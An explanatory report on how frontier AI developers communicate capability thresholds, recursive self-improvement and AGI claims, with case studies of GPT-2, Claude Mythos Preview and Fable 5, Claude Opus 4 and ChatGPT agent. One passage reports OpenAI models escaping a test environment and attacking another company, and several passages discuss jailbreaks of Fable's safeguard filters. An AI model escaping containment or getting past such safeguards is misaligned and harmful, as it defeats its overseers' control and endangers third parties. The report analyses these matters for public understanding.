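# How frontier AI developers communicate capability thresholds and self-improvement claims to the public

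## Thresholds, self-improvement and general intelligence: the terms and the channels

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2019 they have told the public that a model may have become dangerous, that machines as capable as people are near, or that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. Outsiders can seldom check these claims because most of the evidence stays inside the companies. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in January 2026 that policymakers lack a reliable view of how far the companies have automated their own research and rely too heavily on what the companies volunteer, as Axios reported in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The public therefore depends heavily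 on how the companies word their claims, and above all on how they use three terms: capability threshold, recursive self-improvement and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Developers list their thresholds in a published policy called a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers companies name most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

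A hypothetical developer called Tarn worries about attacks on waterworks. It decides that a model crosses its threshold if it gives meaningful help to an untrained person who wants to seize the controls of a town's water plant. To test for this, Tarn's engineers build forty exercises on a simulated plant and decide beforehand that a score of 60 percent will count as a warning. The new model scores 55 percent, but 63 percent when an outside tester gives it better software tools. A committee of Tarn's staff must then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, Tarn has promised to hold the release until filters block such requests and a team watches for misuse.

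The committee has to use judgement to reach its verdict, because there is one score on each side of the line. People at Tarn had already settled much of the outcome when they chose the word "meaningful", picked the forty exercises and set the warning at 60 rather than 50. A simulated plant may also be easier or harder to attack than a real one. After the verdict, somebody still has to decide whether the filters are good enough.

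Real frameworks also leave room for judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores chosen beforehand as warning signs. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Earlier that year, in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed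 its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A definition that includes a number can still be unclear. OpenAI's highest self-improvement threshold depends partly on how fast the company produces a "generational" improvement in its models over several months. A critic objects in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as a generation or how many months it means.

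When the evidence is unclear, a developer may apply a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. This is called precautionary activation, and readers can easily mistake it for a confirmed finding. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal. OpenAI gave no scores. It tightened security, paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and promised tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Its 2025 framework had called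 for a halt to further development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether the August controls were adequate.

Experts can interpret the same threshold definition differently. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company owed the public an explanation of how the threshold works. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Both views appear in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

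### Recursive self-improvement, from Good to the present

The idea of self-improving machines is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this passage, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend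 on the date.

Good's argument leaves open the size of each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later recast the question as one of returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much extra ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself. To see why this matters, suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by one unit, and each later gain is *r* times the gain before it. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total approaches 1/(1 − *r*), which is two units when *r* is one half. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's premises do not fix *r*, and people who know the field disagree about what would keep it low. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber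 sees no limits except computing power and the speed of light, as Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026).

Companies and journalists now use "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, for at least three different things.

The most modest form of AI self-improvement is AI that writes code for AI developers. People choose the task, the model writes the program, and people check it. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers let AI write more than 80 percent of their code but must go through it line by line, because too much of it does not work. Faster coding shortens only the part of a project spent on programming. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team at most doubles its pace.

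AI that runs research under human direction, such as OpenAI's "automated research intern", is more ambitious. The model plans an experiment, carries it out and reads the result, while people set the goal and judge the result. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak in June 2026 that humans still decided which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang saw verification as the larger gap. A system that cannot judge the quality of its own work may stall after a single round.

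Only AI that builds its successor without human help matches Good's argument, in which each version makes a better one. Schlak wrote in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. The computer scientist Jeff Clune estimated about a 10 percent chance that such systems would exist within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised more than $650 million to build them.

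A count of lines of code is evidence about coding, but only weak evidence of whether a model could run a laboratory. Usage has drifted even further, since Axios applied the phrase to models that merely keep learning after training ends.

### Why general intelligence has no agreed test

AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Everybody agrees that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero falls short, because it beats any human at chess but cannot do unrelated tasks such as ordering a meal. People disagree about whether AGI must match an ordinary adult or the best specialist in each field, whether it must succeed once or every time, and whether it must do physical work such as cooking as well as desk work. Any test covers only a few of the many possible tasks, and no institution has the authority to decide which ones count. OpenAI mentions AGI in the opening sentence of its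 Preparedness Framework but ties its thresholds to narrower abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research.

In practice, people argue from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, because their scores are then too close to show which model is stronger. METR's "time horizon" expresses performance in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's chance of success *p* as the human time *t* grows, roughly *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*))). The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which *p* equals one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work unattended, and a model with a five-hour horizon fails about half of the five-hour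 tasks.

Time-horizon estimates become less reliable at the top of the scale. In early March 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the task suite had few very long tasks and that the model had nearly saturated it. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

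METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Work inside the companies also appears harder for models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own research tasks, at 80 percent success, and 41 times Google's figure. The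 ratios are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, but the gap is still large. People who argue that AGI is imminent and people who doubt it can therefore both cite accurate evidence, from the week-long tasks and the failed evaluations respectively.

### The channels

A company describes its models differently in different types of document. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its test results, risks and safeguards, mainly to specialists, customers and officials. The card is usually the most precise account of a single model. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for release, but reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. A risk report is broader and contains more argument. Anthropic uses it to explain how large it thinks the overall danger from its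 models is and why the benefits justify it. The company redacts some material and arranges an outside review where it can.

A research post on the company's website reaches journalists and the wider industry. It may contain good data, but the company chooses the measures and the starting date. Essays and interviews by executives reach the most people but are the least precise. They can include claims with no definition or footnote, such as "We are now, like, in the singularity", which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, according to Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

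Investor documents carry the heaviest legal consequences, because US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions when it registers shares for sale. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. The risk factors in Anthropic's October 2026 filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). They include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Chakravorti, in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), finds that it plays down the danger and presents self-improvement as the core of the business plan.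 These readings are compatible, because the warnings are extreme for a share sale but mild by Anthropic's standards.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still calls its own voluntary. But they became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including how they define and assess thresholds, and to comply with it, though the developer still chooses the thresholds. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May, and Anthropic uses other documents to handle legal requirements that differ from its policy. Anthropic also notes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and not in any statutory sense, so a reader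 cannot assume that a promise in the policy binds the company under California law.

### Five questions for every case

1. What exactly does the speaker claim? "We cannot rule it out" and "the model has reached it" may trigger the same safeguards, but they are different findings.
2. Who defined the term? In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling the productivity of researchers.
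3. What evidence is public? A score means little without the tasks, the tools the model had and the results that the company left out.
4. Who checked it? OpenAI commits to independent testing of capabilities only where it thinks a release warrants it, and then "when available and feasible".
5. What does the speaker gain or lose? A warning can delay a product and invite regulation. It can also advertise the product's power, and a company that is selling shares has reasons to sound both formidable and safe.

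## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest warning a developer can give about a model is to refuse to release it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies later released the same model or a closely related one to the public, so outsiders can compare at least part of each warning with what followed.

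### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, four years before METR proposed capability thresholds. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company was releasing a much smaller version but withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that GPT-2 could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

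OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI reported no test of whether GPT-2 would help a propagandist or a spammer. It published samples that its staff had chosen by hand, and disclosed that a good one took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

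Journalists then wrote that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* recounts. The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's post. The company released the model in stages over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | Published a technical paper |
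| May | 345 million | Gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Reported on replication and on its partners' research |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model with a tool for detecting its text |

As OpenAI had expected, other groups replicated GPT-2. By August the company had spoken with more than five of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The chipmaker NVIDIA had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI knew of no public release at the full size. The software company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, were withholding their own large models. OpenAI's delay therefore depended on other groups also choosing not to release theirs.

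OpenAI's partners found some support for the warning. In research at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. If one article in a hundred were synthetic and the detector also misjudged 5 percent of human writing, people would have written about five of every six articles it flagged.

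When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (The Verge, 2019). In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company added that it could not be aware of every threat. It also cited a Cornell survey that suggested the last step carried little extra risk. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version public since August.

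Critics had by then accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), and also described being "pretty shocked" by the quality of a GPT-2 story about English-speaking unicorns. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected that the company had hinted at danger without backing this up. OpenAI defended the decision as practice for harder cases. Biotechnology and computer security already had long-running debates about what to publish, and the company thought AI would need one too. It kept to its staged release schedule even after others had released larger models, to provide a complete test case. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model on similar grounds, arguing that developers must consider misuse before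 they publish.

The February post also carried a recruitment notice, so it served as advertising. But a sincere company would also have wanted to hire, so the notice doesn't settle OpenAI's motive. EFF's complaint is easier to check, and it holds up because OpenAI announced the danger in February and most of the research that could support it came months later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

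Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, went on to co-found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

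Anthropic could not publish most of the evidence without helping attackers. It described some flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but a match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

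Anthropic gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

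Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because it still needed ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of this class. It wanted to offer such models widely, and planned to test the safeguards on a weaker model first. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name a capability threshold that Mythos Preview had crossed. It also predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in safety, and that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

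### Tests by outsiders

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

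Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the averages are better evidence than the count of full completions. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and finished a second simulation that the earlier version had failed in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

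AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large step forward, but not the idea that Anthropic was alone for long. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also "substantially exceeded" the institute's estimated trend of cyber abilities doubling every 4.7 months.

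A well-known attempt to play down the announcement was *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected one flagship flaw. Only one reconstructed the whole problem in the 27-year-old flaw, and another classified the code as secure.

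Finding a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding the passage among hundreds of thousands of files, and Fort acknowledged that the test left out this search. A reader then pointed out that one small model still reported a flaw after programmers had fixed the code. Fort reran the test on six models, three times each. Every model caught the flaw in the old code every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three never did. A tool that flags sound code would overwhelm the people who have to check its reports. Fort replied that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out errors, so the model itself matters less than Anthropic implied. This is plausible, but AISLE sells such systems and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

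Several prominent critics drew stronger conclusions from the test than it supported. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gary Marcus, Cal Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier all quoted it. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results don't directly refute this, because they measure break-ins and not the search for unknown flaws, but they make it hard to maintain that Mythos Preview was nothing special in April. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers Fort's work and a second attempt to match the findings with public models, and notes that neither ruled out an edge for Mythos in building usable exploits.

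### How many flaws were real, and how many people fixed

The natural way to check Anthropic's headline claim about thousands of flaws is to count them. In the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Outsiders cannot inspect most of these, but a few partners gave figures. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

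Anthropic gave more detail on open-source software. Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws there that it rated as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 of those to be serious as well. From this Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

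*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the latest detailed count. Garrity wrote it for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, nearly five months after the launch. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities. Its public ledger covered 2,736 of them and listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

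The low number of repairs is weak evidence against the model. Maintainers had not yet answered most reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Garrity, who calls such tools "incredibly valuable", objects mainly to inconsistent records. The model's exaggerated severity ratings are a more serious problem for the April announcement, because any total based on them is too high. Still, human reviewers had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws within seven weeks. OpenAI had no comparable evidence for its GPT-2 warning at the same stage.

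### The public release and the June withdrawal

On June 9, nine weeks after refusing to release Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that the model generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview. The public could therefore use a filtered model at least as capable at software work as the one Anthropic had held back.

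Eighteen days before the launch, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It justified the change by citing its filters, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful. Government testers and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking these defences, and none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

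The timing still raised suspicion. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson sympathised with "the cynics" who see Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering for marketing, and asked why the company would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. But Thompson also found Fable extremely impressive and could accept that the slow release was justified. Thompson thinks that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that they also suit its business.

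The release lasted three days. On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used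 export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not provide details of the threat.

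Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed no capabilities unique to Fable. It reported on June 30 that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities Fable had found in Amazon's tests, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts asked officials to lift the restrictions.

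In June, Anthropic used much the same kind of test that Fort had used against it in April, showing other models the same code to see whether they found the same flaw. Its two positions are compatible, because in April it had claimed that the unfiltered model was exceptional, and in June it claimed that this bypass had not reached the model's exceptional capabilities. But someone who remembered only the headlines would have heard the company call its model ordinary two months after calling it uniquely dangerous.

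The government allowed Mythos 5 back to more than 100 US companies and agencies on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Both models returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle.

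### Whether officials cited Anthropic's warnings

The published extracts of Lutnick's order do not cite them. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for more information, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Lawmakers demand answers*.

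Sacks publicly turned Anthropic's words against it. He wrote that the company had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic did not use the word "cyberweapon" in its April announcement. Sacks also accused the company of contradicting everything it had said before by putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, 2026).

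Anthropic's warning may have had more influence indirectly, by shaping how officials judged which models were threats. An unnamed official told Axios that the government did not treat other companies' models as threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. Officials may have set that bar from their own tests, but Anthropic had spent two months publicizing how capable Mythos was. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests as one interpretation that the government punished Anthropic for raising the alarm. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. Nobody has shown that the April warning caused the June order, and Amazon's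 report, the suspicion of Chinese access and an older quarrel with the Pentagon all point to other motives. Still, the episode is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which a frightening announcement does the company no harm.

### What became of the predictions

Each company made claims about what its model could do and predicted how people would use it. The claims about ability were largely accurate. Readers found GPT-2's text nearly as credible as journalism, and Mythos Preview found many serious flaws, though fewer than its own ratings indicated. Both companies also correctly predicted that others would soon match these abilities.

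The forecasts of harm are much harder to judge. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but for nine months the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2. Anthropic's forecast doesn't specify a date or an amount of damage, so a period without harm can't refute it. If partners repair the flaws and the filters work, the harm won't occur, and that would look the same as a false alarm. The release of Fable 5 tests only the filtered product, so it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had given everyone Mythos Preview in April.

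The lack of reported misuse of GPT-2 is a reason to doubt OpenAI's warning, but it hardly refutes it. Critics still cite the episode because the story is short and the ending is known. In their account, OpenAI withheld a text generator as too dangerous, released it nine months later and reported no misuse. This leaves out OpenAI's doubts and its plan from the start to revisit the decision, and it relies heavily on one case. Suppose a reader in February 2019 thought the warning was as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose also that, if the warning was right, there was still an even chance of seeing no misuse while OpenAI withheld the full model. By November, that reader should have lowered the probability that the warning was right from one in two to one in three.

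The GPT-2 precedent is a fair reason to question one step of Anthropic's argument, the inference from what a model can do to the harm it will cause. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write convincing falsehoods and inferred that people would soon use it to do so on a large scale. It later found no strong evidence that they had. Anthropic made a similar inference from software flaws to severe damage. The precedent gives no reason to doubt that the flaws are real, since outside firms checked them and maintainers have begun to repair them. Neither company stated in advance what harm it expected to see, by when, or what result would have shown that it was wrong.

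## Announcing that a threshold may have been reached: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but such decisions are rare. Developers more often release a model with extra safeguards and announce that it may have reached a capability threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In all three cases, the company wrote that it did not know whether the model had reached the threshold.

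### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

At the time, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant that Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and guarded against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

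Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that the company had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". Anthropic's policy required it to raise the safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore needed evidence to keep the weaker safeguards, but not to adopt the stronger ones. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that models in the near future might. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed anything stronger than ASL-3, so readers could tell that the model was below the next threshold, but not whether it had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

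Anthropic described the decision as proactive and pointed out that its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. However, the rule about models not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold would have required the company to act, and the post does not make clear whether Anthropic acted voluntarily or to comply with that rule. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

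The post contains no test results on biological weapons. *Time* magazine had briefly published an article about the decision before the launch. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the article revealed that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic said it was concerned about the model helping with long, end-to-end weapons work beyond what people could already do without language models. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

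Anthropic gave far more detail about the safeguards. It used classifiers, the same kind of filter it later put on Fable 5, to block a narrow class of harmful CBRN material in users' messages and the model's replies. It trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, and uses new attacks to train better classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers require some extra computing and occasionally block legitimate questions. In a later document, it disclosed that it gives some users access to models without these restrictions.

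Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which gives the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic did not publish its own figures, but if the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. The company began this work before it knew what Opus 4 could do. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic started after Sonnet 3.7 because it expected a growing risk that coming models would meet the threshold.

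Press coverage was less careful about the uncertainty. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) correctly reported that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" that the model could help with CBRN weapons. But it opened by calling the decision a sign of how powerful and potentially dangerous AI had become, a claim that Anthropic's uncertainty about one model only weakly supports.

### ChatGPT agent and the "High" biological classification

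ChatGPT agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as planning a holiday. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High is the level below Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and treat it as High. This tells readers less than Anthropic's announcement did, because lacking definitive evidence could mean having almost no evidence or having a great deal that falls just short of proof.

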